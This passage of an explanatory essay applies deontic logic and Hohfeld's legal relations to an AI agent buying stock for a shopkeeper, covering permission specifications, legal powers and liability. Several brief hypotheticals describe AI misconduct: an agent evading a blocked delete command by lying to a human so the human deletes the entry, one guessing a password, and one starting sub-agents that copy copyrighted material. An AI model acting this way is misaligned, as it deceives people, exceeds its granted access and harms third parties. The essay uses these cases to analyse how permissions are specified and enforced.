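Lewis would replace "it shall be that the agent does so-and-so" with "the agent *has an obligation* to do so-and-so". This wording is clearly better for a permissions file, but it affects the counts. The argument that excluded ten of the 36 pairs went from the agent's obligation to a general obligation that F, and from there to a prohibition on Ben. If each party has its own obligations and no axiom connects them, the argument fails and all 36 pairs are consistent. The count of 26 therefore depends on Kanger's logic. Pace and Schapachnik, in *Types of Rights in Interacting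 Two-Party Systems*, also obtained a different set of atomic types when they formalized rights for two-party interactions such as contracts.

Sergot reports that Lindahl came to think Kanger's classification of rights is better understood as a typology of duties. This seems right, since each of the 26 types specifies which duties the agent and Ben have and lack, but not to whom those duties are owed or who can change them.

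## Sergot's general method and the cost of precision

Lindahl's types cover two parties and one state of affairs, such as whether Ben's stock record contains entry r. A real stock record has hundreds of entries, and several people and programs may have access to it. In 2001 Sergot generalized the theory to any number of parties and facts. He also described a computer program to help people apply it, because the lists of positions soon become too long to read.

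### Splitting passivity

Let F again be "Ben's stock record contains entry r". Sergot splits Lindahl's passivity according to whether F is true, which gives four act descriptions:

- EₐF: the agent sees to it that r is in the record.
- Eₐ¬F: the agent sees to it that r is not in the record.
- F ∧ ¬EₐF: r is in the record, but the agent did not see to it.
- ¬F ∧ ¬Eₐ¬F: r is not in the record, but the agent did not see to that.

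Exactly one of these four is true at any time. A position specifies which of the four the rules allow. The rules must allow at least one, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 positions. Three of Lindahl's seven types forbid passivity and are unchanged. Each of the other four splits into three, because the rules can allow the agent to be passive when r is present, when r is absent, or in both cases.

Suppose Ben wants every entry about a repair to come from Ada's agent, so that he knows whom to ask about mistakes. The agent may add such an entry, delete it or do nothing, and these permissions make up Lindahl's T1. But if an entry is there that the agent did not add, somebody has broken Ben's rule. T1 doesn't include this rule, but one of Sergot's three versions of T1 does.

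### How fast the list grows

To describe what everyone does about one fact, we answer one yes-or-no question about the fact (is it true?) and one about each party (did this party see to it that things are as they are?). With m parties and n facts, there are (m+1)n questions and therefore N = 2^((m+1)n) act descriptions. The number of positions is 2^N − 1.

| Parties | Facts | Act descriptions | Positions |
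|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 255 |
| 2 | 2 | 64 | 2⁶⁴ − 1, or about 18 quintillion |
| 4 | 3 | 32,768 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ − 1, a number with 9,865 digits |

Even these numbers leave out some acts, such as seeing to it that at least one of two facts is true. Sergot sees no problem in principle with including them, but doubts that the extra precision is worth the trouble.

Some of the growth is useful, because rules often connect facts. Sergot's example is two neighbours who may each put up a fence at the front or at the back, but perhaps not both. Ada's agent may put a bicycle on the "in stock" list or the "sold" list, but shouldn't put it on both at once. A permissions file with a separate entry for each list cannot express that rule, so the agent could follow both entries and still advertise a bicycle that somebody has already bought.

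### The car park

Sergot tries out the method on a university car park. An administrator with two cars may park there. The university has banned a disgraced colleague, who has one car. The other two parties are a passer-by and a gatekeeper who controls access. The last row of the table covers this example, which has four parties and three facts (whether each car is in the car park).

That list is too long to read through to find the right position, so Sergot narrows it down by asking questions, starting with coarse ones. He calls this refinement. Suppose, for example, that Ben has told Ada only that r must be in his record (OF).

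1. In two of the four act descriptions r is missing, so Ben's instruction forbids both.
2. That leaves EₐF and F ∧ ¬EₐF. The rules must allow at least one of them, so 2² − 1 = 3 positions remain out of 15.
3. Ada asks whether the agent may see to it that r is there. If not, it has to leave the job to someone else.
4. If it may, she asks whether it may also leave the job to someone else. If not, the agent has an obligation to see to it, and otherwise it has a choice.

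For the car park, Sergot begins with what is obvious from the story. The banned car may not be there, and each of the administrator's cars may be there or not. He sets aside the passer-by and the gatekeeper, and divides what remains into one problem about the administrator's two cars and another about the banned car. Some of the questions that come up are:

- May both of the administrator's cars be in the car park at the same time?
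- May one of them be there if the administrator did not see to it?
- May the banned colleague see to it that one of them is there?
- May the administrator see to it that the colleague's car is *not* there?

Sergot calls the answer to the last question "far from clear", because it depends on what "see to it" covers. Telling the gatekeeper about the car seems fine, but letting down its tyres does not.

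About a dozen questions settle the two smaller problems, and about a dozen more settle the position of both car owners toward all three cars. The passer-by and the gatekeeper would need more questions of the same kind.

Twenty-four questions are surprisingly few, since yes-or-no answers to them can distinguish only about 17 million positions, a tiny fraction of those that the formula gives for two parties and three facts. The method can be so quick because one prohibition settles many finer questions. If the banned car may not be there at all, then the administrator and the colleague may not cause it to be there, either separately or together. A permission settles much less, since it implies only that *some* way of bringing about the result is acceptable. So Ada should expect a longer interview if her agent may do a great deal to other people's holdings, with many exceptions, than if it may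 do little.

When some questions have no answer yet, Sergot leaves the result as a disjunction, a statement that one of several positions holds. For example, Ben may have agreed that the agent can add r or do nothing, but not have considered whether it can delete r. The agent's type is then "T1 or T2", and a program that required a single type would have to guess between them. Both types allow the agent to add r or do nothing, so it can safely do either, but it should ask Ben before deleting r.

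Jones and Sergot (1992), in *Formal Specification of Security Requirements using the Theory of Normative Positions*, also applied the method to computer security, using it to make access-control requirements precise. Their examples include access to sensitive medical information in a hospital database. These demonstrations, by people who developed the theory, show that its questions can expose gaps in a vague rule, but not that a shopkeeper could answer them without help.

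### Keeping an entry out and deleting it

Sergot compares the gatekeeper to a "file monitor", a person or program that controls access to a computer file. The entries in the file correspond to cars in the car park, and someone has to specify who may insert and delete them. A gatekeeper who may turn a banned car away but not remove it corresponds to an AI agent that may block new entries in Ben's record but not delete old ones.

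Eₐ¬F describes both blocking r and deleting it, so the permission to block would be PEₐ¬F and the ban on deleting would be ¬PEₐ¬F, which contradict each other.

Sergot's remedy is to describe the record before and after the act. He writes 0:F for "F is true before" and 1:F for "F is true after". Ben's rule becomes:

PEₐ(0:¬F ∧ 1:¬F) ∧ ¬PEₐ(0:F ∧ 1:¬F)

The agent may see to it that an absent entry stays out of the record, but must not see to it that an existing entry disappears. These are different acts, so the permission and the prohibition no longer conflict. Ben could also replace the permission with an obligation, O(0:¬F → Eₐ1:¬F), which requires the agent to keep r out whenever it is not already there. That would be much more demanding, because the agent would fail if r got in by any route.

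Sergot (2014), in *Norms, Actions, Games*, describes the general idea as a combination of two approaches. Philosophers' logics of action mostly concern who is responsible for an outcome, while computer scientists more often describe actions as transitions from one state to another. Specifying an agent's permissions requires both. A reader can't tell from a log showing only the record before and after whether the agent or one of Ben's employees deleted r, and can't tell from the operator E alone whether there was anything to delete.

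Sergot and Richards (2001) also distinguish permission to bring about a new state of affairs from permission to sustain an existing one. For example, an agent with permission to sustain r could restore it from a backup whenever a fault threatened to erase it, without having permission to add entries of its own. Earlier philosophers had contrasted sustaining a state with letting it remain, where the person does nothing and nature takes its course. Sergot warns that the contrast gets more complicated when other people are also acting. If Ben's assistant deletes r while the agent does nothing, the agent has let r disappear, but the assistant caused the change, not nature.

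Comparing two moments is still not enough for acts that take time. In Sergot's example, Alice may park only if it is raining, which could mean when she starts, when she finishes, or throughout. He thinks the first reading is the most natural, but it would require far-reaching changes to the logic of action. Ada would face the same problem if her agent were allowed to edit Ben's record only while his online shop was closed, and a long update was still running when the shop opened. She can solve it by writing down which moment counts, even if the logic has no symbol for it.

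### When more precision stops helping

"Sees to it that" specifies a result and who is responsible for it, and most logics of action describe that responsibility very abstractly. Sergot warns that people easily misread the expression as the name of an act. For example, "The colleague sees to it that the administrator's car is in the car park" does not mean that the colleague parks the car.

This warning is more pressing for an AI agent. Suppose its rules forbid it to see to it that r is gone, and a programmer implements this by blocking the "delete" command. The agent could still send Ben's assistant a false message that the bicycle has been sold. If the assistant then deletes the entry, r is gone even though the agent never used the command. Whether the agent "saw to" the deletion depends on which logic of E the programmer has chosen. The abstract wording can cover routes that a list of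 commands would miss, but only if Ada decides what counts as seeing to something *through* another person, and blocking one command won't enforce her decision.

Logicians can describe such cases by putting one E inside another. Eₐ¬EₓF means that the agent sees to it that Ben does not see to it that r is in the record. Positions about control of this kind multiply quickly. For one party acting on another's acts toward a single fact, Sergot counts 16 act descriptions and so 65,535 positions. (In some logics nobody can see to it that somebody else sees to something, which reduces the count to 12 descriptions and 4,095 positions.)

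He then applies them to the gatekeeper, assuming that the gatekeeper may stop the banned colleague from parking. Four descriptions of what happens between the two men remain possible. In one, the gatekeeper makes the colleague keep his own car out. In another, the colleague keeps it out and the gatekeeper is not responsible for that. Sergot finds these distinctions hard to put into words and suspects they offer "a level of precision that is simply unusable in practice".

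He is probably right about the complete list. Individual rules of this form can still be worth having, such as a rule forbidding Ada's agent to get a second AI agent to delete Ben's entries. Ada can add such a rule when she sees a need, without considering the other 65,000 positions.

### Hohfeld's lowest common denominators

Sergot concludes from the way the numbers grow that there is "no point in searching" for a set of basic types, however large, that could express all normative relations between two parties. Someone can always refine a list, including Lindahl's seven types and Kanger's six, by adding another fact, party or level of control.

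New kinds of act also lengthen the list. Sergot discusses a theory by Andrew Jones and Xavier Parent in which "is told that" replaces "sees to it that". If Ben wants to know whether his bicycle is ready, there are four possibilities: he is told that it is ready, told that it isn't, told both, or told nothing. These give 15 positions, but none includes whether the bicycle is ready, so they can't be used to distinguish an honest answer from a lie. Adding that fact gives eight possibilities and 255 positions.

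Sergot directs his conclusion at Hohfeld, who called his eight terms the "lowest common denominators" of the law. The conclusion refutes Hohfeld only if Hohfeld needed a finite list of complete positions. A few basic terms can generate an unlimited number of positions, just as a limited number of elements can form an unlimited number of compounds. Sergot himself builds all his positions from O, P, E and a few logical connectives.

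Joint obligations are harder to express in Hohfeld's terms. Suppose the agent or Cleo must put r in the record, but neither has to do it if the other does. This is O(EₐF ∨ E꜀F), where c is Cleo, and it implies neither OEₐF nor OE꜀F. Hohfeld's relations hold between two people, so no single Hohfeldian duty corresponds to the formula. But he could say that the agent and Cleo each owe Ben a duty to put r in unless the other does.

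This answer works, but it makes the description of the act longer. Hohfeld's list can stay short because the F in Duty(x, y, F) can be as complicated as anyone likes. F has to include times, other parties and levels of control, and the eight terms don't help with writing it. His hope is therefore realistic for the kinds of legal relation but not for the acts they concern. No supplier can sell Ada a complete list of permissions to tick, so she has to keep refining the descriptions until the remaining differences no longer matter to her, Ben or anyone else the agent might affect.

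### Relations that no court has settled

Asking more questions helps only if somebody can answer them. The agent's login shows stock quantities that Ben's terms put off limits. *Van Buren* left open whether looking at them would exceed the agent's authorized access, and neither Ben nor Ada can settle that. A disjunction can record that the agent either has or lacks a duty not to look, but not which is more likely.

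Sichelman (2025), in *The Mathematical Structure of the Law*, argues that nearly all logical models of Hohfeld's relations make two assumptions that fail in such cases. They assume that all relevant information is knowable, and that the boundaries of legal relations are definite enough for someone with that information to work out which relations apply to whom. He also objects that these models don't connect easily with quantities such as entropy and information content.

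Sichelman proposes to represent unsettled relations by adapting the mathematics of quantum mechanics. A particle's spin can be in a *superposition* of "up" and "down", and measuring it yields one or the other with a certain probability. Similarly, the agent's legal relation to Ben could be a superposition of duty and no duty until a court decides. In quantum notation this would be α|duty⟩ + β|no duty⟩, where |α|² is the probability that the court finds a duty and |β|² the probability that it doesn't. Sichelman means this as a model of "ontological" indeterminacy, in which there is no answer yet for lawyers to discover.

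He had earlier proposed a measure of legal uncertainty in *Quantifying Legal Entropy* (2021), based on Claude Shannon's definition of entropy in information theory. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes", Shannon's formula is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a court is as likely to find a duty as not, the entropy is 1 bit. If Ben rewrites his terms so that the probability of a duty rises to 90%, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and a binding decision would reduce it to zero. Ben could use the entropy to compare two drafts of his terms. But it is also about 0.47 bits when the probability of a duty is 10%, so the agent can't decide whether to open the file from the entropy alone.

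The quantum model is harder to justify for Ada's purposes. For a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a court will find a duty, a superposition gives the same probabilities as an ordinary estimate of 70%. The two approaches can give different results when several questions interact, for instance if the order in which courts decide them affects the answers, though ordinary conditional probabilities can represent many of these cases too. Both approaches also need someone to estimate the probabilities, and writing a lawyer's guess as |α|² doesn't make it more reliable.

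If the agent is unsure whether it owes Ben a duty not to look at his stock quantities, it can also ask him for permission, which is easier than predicting a court's decision. If Ben agrees, he releases the agent from any such duty to him, whatever a court would have decided.

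## Logics of legal power

Kanger's language can describe which duties an AI agent is allowed to create for other people, but not which ones it would succeed in creating. Logicians have proposed several formulas to fill this gap, and we can compare them using a single purchase. Ben offers to sell Ada's shop a bicycle for $400. Ada's agent has general authority to buy stock in her name, so if it accepts, she will owe Ben $400. But she has privately told it to spend no more than $300 on any bicycle. Suppose the law treats this limit as a matter between Ada and her agent, so Ben can rely on an acceptance that exceeds it.

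Under a good formula, the agent should have the power to accept Ben's offer but not the permission. If Ben revokes the offer on Tuesday, the agent should lose that power, even if Ada drops the limit and tells the agent to go ahead.

### Permission to create a duty

Dong and Roy (2021), in *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences*, report that Lars Lindahl defined a power in 1977 as a permission to see to it that somebody has an obligation. Let a be the agent, p be Ada (its principal) and F be "Ben receives $400". The agent's power to accept is then:

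PEₐOEₚF

In words, the agent may see to it that Ada is obliged to see to it that Ben receives $400. The formula uses no new symbols, so everything that follows from the axioms for O, P and E also applies to powers.

Defining power as PEₐOEₚF gives the wrong answer both before and after Ben revokes his offer. On Monday, Ada's limit forbids the agent to commit her to $400, so the formula is false and the agent has no power under this definition, although its acceptance would bind her. On Tuesday, after Ben has revoked the offer, Ada orders the agent to close the deal. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so OEₐOEₚF implies PEₐOEₚF, and the agent has a power under the definition. But it actually has none, because Ada's order can't revive Ben's offer.

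P also means only that there is no obligation to the contrary. Nobody has forbidden Cleo, a customer, to make Ada owe Ben $400, because nobody thinks she could, so under the formula Cleo has this power too. Lindahl's formula fails to distinguish what someone legally can do from what they legally may do, for which German lawyers have separate terms (*rechtliches Können* and *rechtliches Dürfen*).

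*The Order of Physical Law* (2025) notes more generally that standard deontic logic covers only Hohfeld's first-order relations, so any change in the rules has to come from outside the system. For example, the formula PEₐOEₚF cannot represent the situation before the acceptance, when Ada owed Ben nothing.

### Acts that count as other acts

In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot introduced a connective for counts-as rules. A ⇒ₛ B means that, in institution s, A counts as B. Let s be the law of contract and M be "Ben has an acceptance from Ada's shop". The agent's power becomes:

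EₐM ⇒ₛ OEₚF

In the law of contract, the agent's sending the acceptance email counts as making Ada obliged to pay. A further operator, Dₛ, means "it is official in s that", and the logic contains the principle (A ⇒ₛ B) → (A → DₛB). So from the rule and the fact that the agent sent the email, we can derive DₛOEₚF, which means it is official in the law of contract that Ada must pay.

The rule designates the agent, so it gives Cleo no power. It doesn't include Ada's limit, so the agent can bind her for $400. The rule is also relative to an institution, so the same email could count as a purchase in contract law but have no effect under the rules of an online marketplace that recognizes only clicks on its "buy" button.

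A revoked offer is harder to handle, because the rule counts an acceptance even if the agent sends it on Wednesday, after the revocation. We can add the condition that Ben's offer is open, but the connective doesn't represent time, so it doesn't specify when the offer opens or closes. The rule also doesn't record that accepting the offer closes it, so a program that relied on the rule alone might treat a duplicate email as a second purchase.

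Markovich objects that this is power in the philosopher John Searle's sense, which rests on people's general acceptance that one thing counts as another. Hohfeld was interested in who can change *whose* position. Jones and Sergot's formula can include Ben as the person Ada owes if we write that into B, but their logic doesn't require us to.

### Competence and practical ability

Markovich's own formula, from 2020, is a conditional like her definition of duty. Simplified and applied to the purchase, it is:

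Power(AI, Ada, accept) ↔ □(accept → Duty(Ada, Ben, pay))

The agent has the power if and only if, necessarily, if the agent accepts, Ada has a duty to pay Ben. In the full version, the result can be that the other party gains or loses a duty, or gains or loses a power. The act must be one that the law itself defines, such as buying. Markovich treats all such acts as utterances in a broad sense, so a customer who silently takes a bar of chocolate and puts money on the counter has still "said" that he is buying it.

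Not every utterance works. Markovich could write and sign, before witnesses, a statement that she transfers Trump Tower to her reader, and nothing would happen. She defines the lack of a power accordingly:

¬Power(AI, Ada, accept) ↔ ◇(accept ∧ ¬Duty(Ada, Ben, pay))

The diamond ◇ means "possibly". The agent lacks the power if it can utter the acceptance without Ada having to pay. This separates legal competence from practical ability, since the agent can still type "we accept" after Ben has revoked his offer, but doing so no longer binds Ada. The formula also specifies whom the power is held over. Markovich points out that no US state has the power to summon her for jury service, because she is Hungarian, though each state has that power over most of its own citizens.

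She concedes that her formula allows "trivial" powers. Suppose Ada has to pay her taxes whatever anyone does. Then "necessarily, if the agent accepts Ben's offer, Ada has to pay her taxes" is true even though accepting the offer changes nothing, so the agent seems to have a power over Ada's taxes.

To interpret the formula, Markovich borrows from public announcement logic, which describes what people know after a public statement. An announcement deletes every possible world in which it is false. The agent's acceptance deletes the worlds in which the agent didn't accept, and we check what Ada owes in those that remain. Dong and Roy object that deleted worlds can't come back, so a later decision can't undo the acceptance. But Ben and Ada might well agree the next day to call off the sale.

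### Updating the norms

Dong and Roy treat a power as an available update to the norms. For each ordered pair of parties, their model ranks possible situations by how well they fit what the first party owes the second. Ada has a duty to pay Ben if she pays in all the best situations in the ranking for her duties to him. The agent's acceptance works as follows:

1. On Monday, situations in which Ada pays Ben $400 rank no higher than those in which she doesn't, so she has no duty to pay.
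2. The acceptance has a precondition, which is that Ben's offer is open. If he has revoked it, the agent can't perform this legal act, whatever it types.
3. If the precondition holds, the update puts every situation in which Ada pays above every situation in which she doesn't.
4. Where the update treats two situations alike, the old ranking still decides between them, so Ada's other duties to Ben stay as they were.

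Let ⟨a⟩T mean that someone can perform the act a now and that the legal position T holds afterwards. If the agent's possible acts are a₁, a₂ and so on, it has a power to bring about T when:

⟨a₁⟩T ∨ ⟨a₂⟩T ∨ …

T can be a relation between two other parties. Here, the agent changes what Ada owes Ben. Judges and registrars also have powers of this kind.

This first definition still gives the agent a power over Ada's taxes, because her duty to pay them holds after the acceptance, as it did before. Dong and Roy therefore offer a second, "local" definition, which requires the agent to have an act that would end T if T holds now, or establish T if it doesn't. An immunity means that T holds and none of the other party's acts would end it. This removes the trivial powers, but whether the agent has a power now depends on the situation. The agent can't have a power to create Ada's duty to pay and a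 power to cancel it at the same time, since the duty either exists or doesn't.

Updates can also be reversed. In Dong and Roy's main example, Ivy parks without displaying a permit, and John, a parking officer, issues a ticket that creates her duty to pay a fine. His superior, Mary, can then cancel the ticket and restore the original ranking.

Ada's spending limit closely resembles their example from German contract law. A buyer's representative has instructions to spend no more than 500 euros and spends 600. The purchase is valid, and the buyer owes the shop 600 euros, although the representative had no permission to make it. (German law makes exceptions, for instance if the shop should have known about the limit.) To represent this, Dong and Roy use a constant V, "there is a violation", and count an act as permitted if someone can perform it without making V true:

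P(a) = ⟨a⟩¬V

When Ada's agent accepts, the update makes Ada owe Ben $400 and makes V true, so the agent had the power but not the permission. However, the modeler has to write the violation into the act's results by hand, because the logic doesn't derive it from Ada's $300 limit. An agent therefore couldn't use the formula to find out whether a purchase is permitted.

The rankings also produce some odd duties. John's ticket cuts Ivy's situation off from all the others, so it becomes the best one available to her, and the model treats whatever is true in the best situations as obligatory. It therefore correctly implies that the city has a claim that Ivy pay the fine, but it also implies that the city has a claim that she park without displaying a permit. Dong and Roy acknowledge this and attribute it to a problem in their account of conditional duties that most ranking-based theories share.

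Dong and Roy's logic has a complete set of axioms, and they can translate any statement about positions after an act into a statement about positions before it. This could help a program predict the effects of an acceptance. But the translations are so long that they don't claim to have learned much from them about how powers relate to duties. Van Eijck and Ju (2016), in *Modelling Legal Relations With Dynamic Logic*, take a related approach in which each party controls certain elementary facts. They call their model a "gross oversimplification" because it leaves out the flow of time. Dong and Roy add that it leaves out third parties, so it couldn't represent a court that declares Ada's purchase void.

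### The next moment

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, put time into the formula. (STIT stands for "sees to it that".) They write [a] for Eₐ and X for "at the next moment". Adapted from their example, in which someone has an offer of a phone, the agent's power is:

◇[a]X(Duty(Ada, Ben, pay) ∧ Duty(Ben, Ada, deliver))

The agent can perform an act that would ensure that, at the next moment, Ada has to pay and Ben has to deliver. X ("at the next moment") is necessary because Rong and Ding assume that what everyone ought to do *now* is already fixed, so an act can change only later duties. Unlike Dong and Roy's formula, theirs doesn't depend on a particular list of acts. They also prove that the logic is decidable, meaning a program can always work out whether a formula is valid.

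They admit two weaknesses. The choice of the next moment is somewhat arbitrary, since a power might take effect later. And ◇ expresses physical possibility, so the agent loses its legal power whenever its internet connection fails. Their alternative is:

□G′([a]M → X Duty(Ada, Ben, pay))

G′ means "now and at all future times". On this version, the agent has the power if Ada's duty would always follow its acceptance, even if the agent can't send an acceptance. But a conditional is true if its first part is never true, so an agent that could never send Ben an acceptance would have the power to make Ada owe Ben any sum. The first formula instead makes the power depend too much on ability. Rong and Ding present both formulas only as approximations.

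### When the other party has to recognize the act

Ben also has to recognize the agent's email as an acceptance. Sileno, Boer and van Engers, in *On the Interactional Meaning of Fundamental Legal Concepts*, model a sale as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move through the steps of a process. Each party has separate steps for acting and for recognizing the other's acts. If the agent doesn't recognize Ben's offer, there is no acceptance and nobody owes anything. If the agent accepts but Ben doesn't recognize the acceptance, the sale fails.

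They conclude that a liability is an obligation to recognize that an act has changed the legal positions. An act can be obligatory, forbidden or neither, so they expand each of Hohfeld's two squares into a prism with a negative side. The first prism splits duty into a duty to act and a duty to refrain. The second adds a new pair of positions, which the last row shows for the agent's acceptance:

| Ben's position | What it requires of him | The agent's position |
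|---|---|---|
| Liability | He must treat the acceptance as effective. | Power |
| Immunity | He may treat it as effective or ignore it. | Disability |
| Negative liability | He must not treat it as effective. | Negative power |

Their example of negative liability is the Dutch Act of Abjuration of 1581, in which the States General declared that the king of Spain had forfeited his sovereignty, and resolved neither to acknowledge it nor to let others do so. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) describes the negative positions as relevant to undermining institutions, but these positions could also protect an institution. If someone hacks Ada's agent, Ben's software might act on the agent's messages even if they have no legal effect. A rule that forbids other shops to treat the messages as acceptances would be safer than only denying them legal effect.

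The middle row is less convincing. For Hohfeld, an immunity means that the acceptance doesn't change Ben's position, not that he can choose whether it does. If Ben can turn a late acceptance into a sale by recognizing it, he also has a power, which we should list separately.

### After a missed payment

Suppose the sale goes through and Ada then pays late. A contrary-to-duty rule covers what happens after someone fails to fulfil a duty. *Contrary-to-Duty Rights* (Dong, van der Torre and Yu, 2025) distinguishes three possible outcomes. The creditor's claim to a remedy may arise automatically, or only if the creditor uses a power to declare a breach. Alternatively, the parties may revise the original duty, so that there is no breach to remedy.

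Their main example is a municipality that hires a contractor to renovate a public park. The contract moves through the following states:

1. The contractor has a claim to payment on time, and the municipality has the matching duty.
2. The due date passes without payment, which opens a case.
3. If the contract provides for an automatic remedy, the contractor immediately has a claim to compensation. Once the municipality has settled it, the case closes.
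4. If the contract instead gives the contractor a power to declare a breach, the municipality owes no compensation yet. The contractor can declare the breach, wait, or agree with the municipality on a revision.
5. If the contractor declares the breach, its claim to compensation arises, and the parties can no longer revise the duty in this case.
6. If they agree on a new deadline, say 30 days later, the contractor can no longer declare a breach of the old one. The contract returns to step 1 with a new set of claims.
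7. If there is a genuine exception, such as a budget freeze that the contract recognizes, the contractor can't declare a breach at all. The parties can still revise the deadline or end the contract.

Using ⟨V⟩ for the contractor's declaration and ⟨R⟩ for a joint revision, the choice in step 4 is between:

- ⟨V⟩Claim(contractor, municipality, compensation)
- ⟨R⟩Claim(contractor, municipality, payment within 30 days)

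The distinction matters for any software that tracks debts. If Ada's agent recorded compensation as due whenever a payment was late, it would be wrong about every contract that requires a declaration. Some details are harder to accept. An automatic remedy blocks revision, for instance, although two parties can normally agree to replace a late fee with a new deadline. Dong and colleagues also exclude contradictory claims by different people against the same party, which brings back the problem of the bicycle promised to both Cleo and Dan.

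The system lists which acts are admissible in each state but never chooses between them. An AI agent representing each party does that by weighing reasons. Dong and colleagues adapt a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker, in which a reason has separate weights for *justifying* an act and for *requiring* it. Act x is permissible against act y if the reasons for x justify it at least as strongly as the reasons for y require y. In the park example, the weights are:

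| Act | Total justifying weight | Total requiring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the deadline by 30 days | 5 | 4 |
| Declare a breach | 3 | 3 |

Revision is permissible because 5 is at least 3, but declaring a breach is not, because 3 is less than 4. The agent therefore has to prefer revision. A 30-day extension is also preferable to waiting. Neither a 30-day nor a 14-day extension is required over the other, and the agent picks 14 days because it is fairer to the contractor. It then proposes the 14-day extension to the municipality's agent, which weighs the proposal independently and can refuse. Language models may help to find reasons and draft explanations, but they don't set the weights.

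Dong and colleagues say that weights should come from policy, precedent and evidence, but they stipulate their own. Adding one point to the weight of the contractor's need for cash would make declaring a breach permissible. Half the requiring weight for revision comes from the harm that a sanction would do to the *municipality's* reputation, a harm that a contractor may not want its own agent to count. They also don't compare the 14-day extension with waiting or declaring a breach, although their rule requires an act to win every such comparison.

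They describe the system as a proof of concept and leave its semantics, the exact account of when each formula is true, to later work. This omission leaves one of their rules unclear. They write the rule that a declaration blocks revision as ⟨V⟩[R]⊥, where [R]⊥ means that revision is impossible. On the usual reading, ⟨V⟩ also implies that the contractor *can* declare a breach. If the rule held in every state, no exception could prevent a declaration, which contradicts step 7. They presumably mean [V][R]⊥, "after any declaration, revision is impossible", but a programmer would have to guess which reading is intended.

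An AI agent may also be unable to perform an act on the list. The contractor might have the power to declare a breach while its software cannot access the website where the municipality receives notices. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) addresses such mismatches in systems of AI agents. It relates powers and duties to what agents can do as a process runs, so that designers can find "lingering powers" and obligations that nobody can satisfy. It treats ability as a precondition for attributing powers soundly, especially in computing. That would be too strict as a definition of legal power, because the contractor could still send a letter. But the contractor should check what the software can do before relying on it, because under this kind of contract the contractor gets no compensation until somebody declares the breach.

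## Who holds the position when an AI acts

In the formulas so far, "AI" could stand for either the agent or Ada. Ben needs to know which one it means, because he can sue Ada but not the agent, which is a program.

Hohfeld's relations hold between persons. A legal person need not be human, since a company can own property and owe money, but current law does not treat software as a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe AI as mere property, with no rights, duties or direct liability. Idaho and Utah have statutes against granting AI personhood.

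This causes trouble for the definition of a privilege as the absence of a duty to refrain:

1. Software can't owe duties, so the agent owes Ben no duty to leave his stock record alone: ¬Duty(agent, Ben, not-alter).
2. By the definition, the agent has a privilege of altering it: Privilege(agent, Ben, alter).

By the same argument, a falling rock would have a privilege of landing on Ben's bicycles, so the definition must also require that both parties are persons. Under that condition, the agent has neither a duty to leave the record alone nor a privilege of altering it, and duty and privilege are opposites only for parties that can have duties. Immunity needs the same condition. Software has no legal powers, so without the condition Ben would be "immune" against the agent, even though he could lose his ten bicycles when it sells them for Ada.

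Being a person may itself involve several conditions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. Under maritime law, for instance, a claimant can sue a ship, and a court can seize and sell it if the owners don't appear, without anyone treating the ship as conscious or entitled to vote. So a lawmaker could ask separately whether an AI agent can owe duties, have claims or exercise powers.

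### Three meanings of "the AI has a privilege"

On the *instrument reading*, the privilege is Ada's, and she exercises it through the agent. On the *duty-bearer reading*, the agent itself can owe duties, so it can also be free of them. On the *specification reading*, the sentence is a line in a design document and gives nobody a legal position.

| Act | Instrument reading | Duty-bearer reading | Specification reading |
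|---|---|---|---|
| Reading Ben's price page | Ada owes Ben no duty not to read it through the agent. | The agent owes Ben no such duty. | The agent's rules allow it to open the page. |
| Altering his stock record | Ada wrongs Ben. | The agent wrongs Ben, and Ada may wrong him too. | The agent breaks its rules. Whether anyone wrongs Ben is a separate matter. |
| Selling his ten bicycles | Ada exercises a power and breaches a duty. | The agent breaches a duty, but the power is still Ada's, because she is the merchant. | The rules forbid the sale but can't determine who owns the bicycles afterwards. |

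The instrument reading fits current law best, but it is weak for the many duties that depend on what someone knew or intended, because an AI agent can do things its owner neither knew about nor intended. In an example from Mukherjee and Chang, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and it starts several other AI agents that copy a large amount of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software, and the user can argue that a general request for a report is not an act of copying. Ada could make a similar argument if she asked her agent to find out what Ben had in stock and it guessed his password.

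But this shows only that Ada might escape liability, not that the agent holds the position instead. The law could close the gap by giving her a duty to supervise the agent with reasonable care. Mukherjee and Chang also look for a responsible human. They would have courts treat a system's pursuit of goals as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight and its safeguards as evidence of care, and then trace these to the people who built, configured or used it. Blaming the software has not worked well as a defence so far. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

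The reply fails if no one has Ada's role. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, there is no one to hold the position that the instrument reading assigns to Ada.

### Duties without rights

If Ada told a human assistant to falsify Ben's record, the assistant would have his own duty to Ben not to do it, and could refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of proposals to make AI agents obey the law, quotes the argument that agency law developed on the assumption that agents have an independent obligation to follow the law. On this argument, that obligation keeps principals from profiting by shifting harm onto others, and replacing the assistant with software that has no duties removes the safeguard.

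O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents. The agents would be "legal actors", with duties but no rights, and developers would design them to refuse illegal acts even when the acts would benefit their principals. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the duties come first because "AIs should follow the law" is at present as empty as "cows should follow the law", since courts generally can't assess the legality of an act by something without legal status.

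In Hohfeld's terms, "no rights" has to mean "no claims". An agent that can owe duties has a privilege wherever it owes none, so it would itself have a privilege of reading Ben's price page. But Ben's duty not to crash the server would still be owed to Ada. The protection that Sergot derived for anyone who owes a duty would also belong to Ada. If a customer locks the gate against a delivery, she can wrong only Ada, because the agent has no claims.

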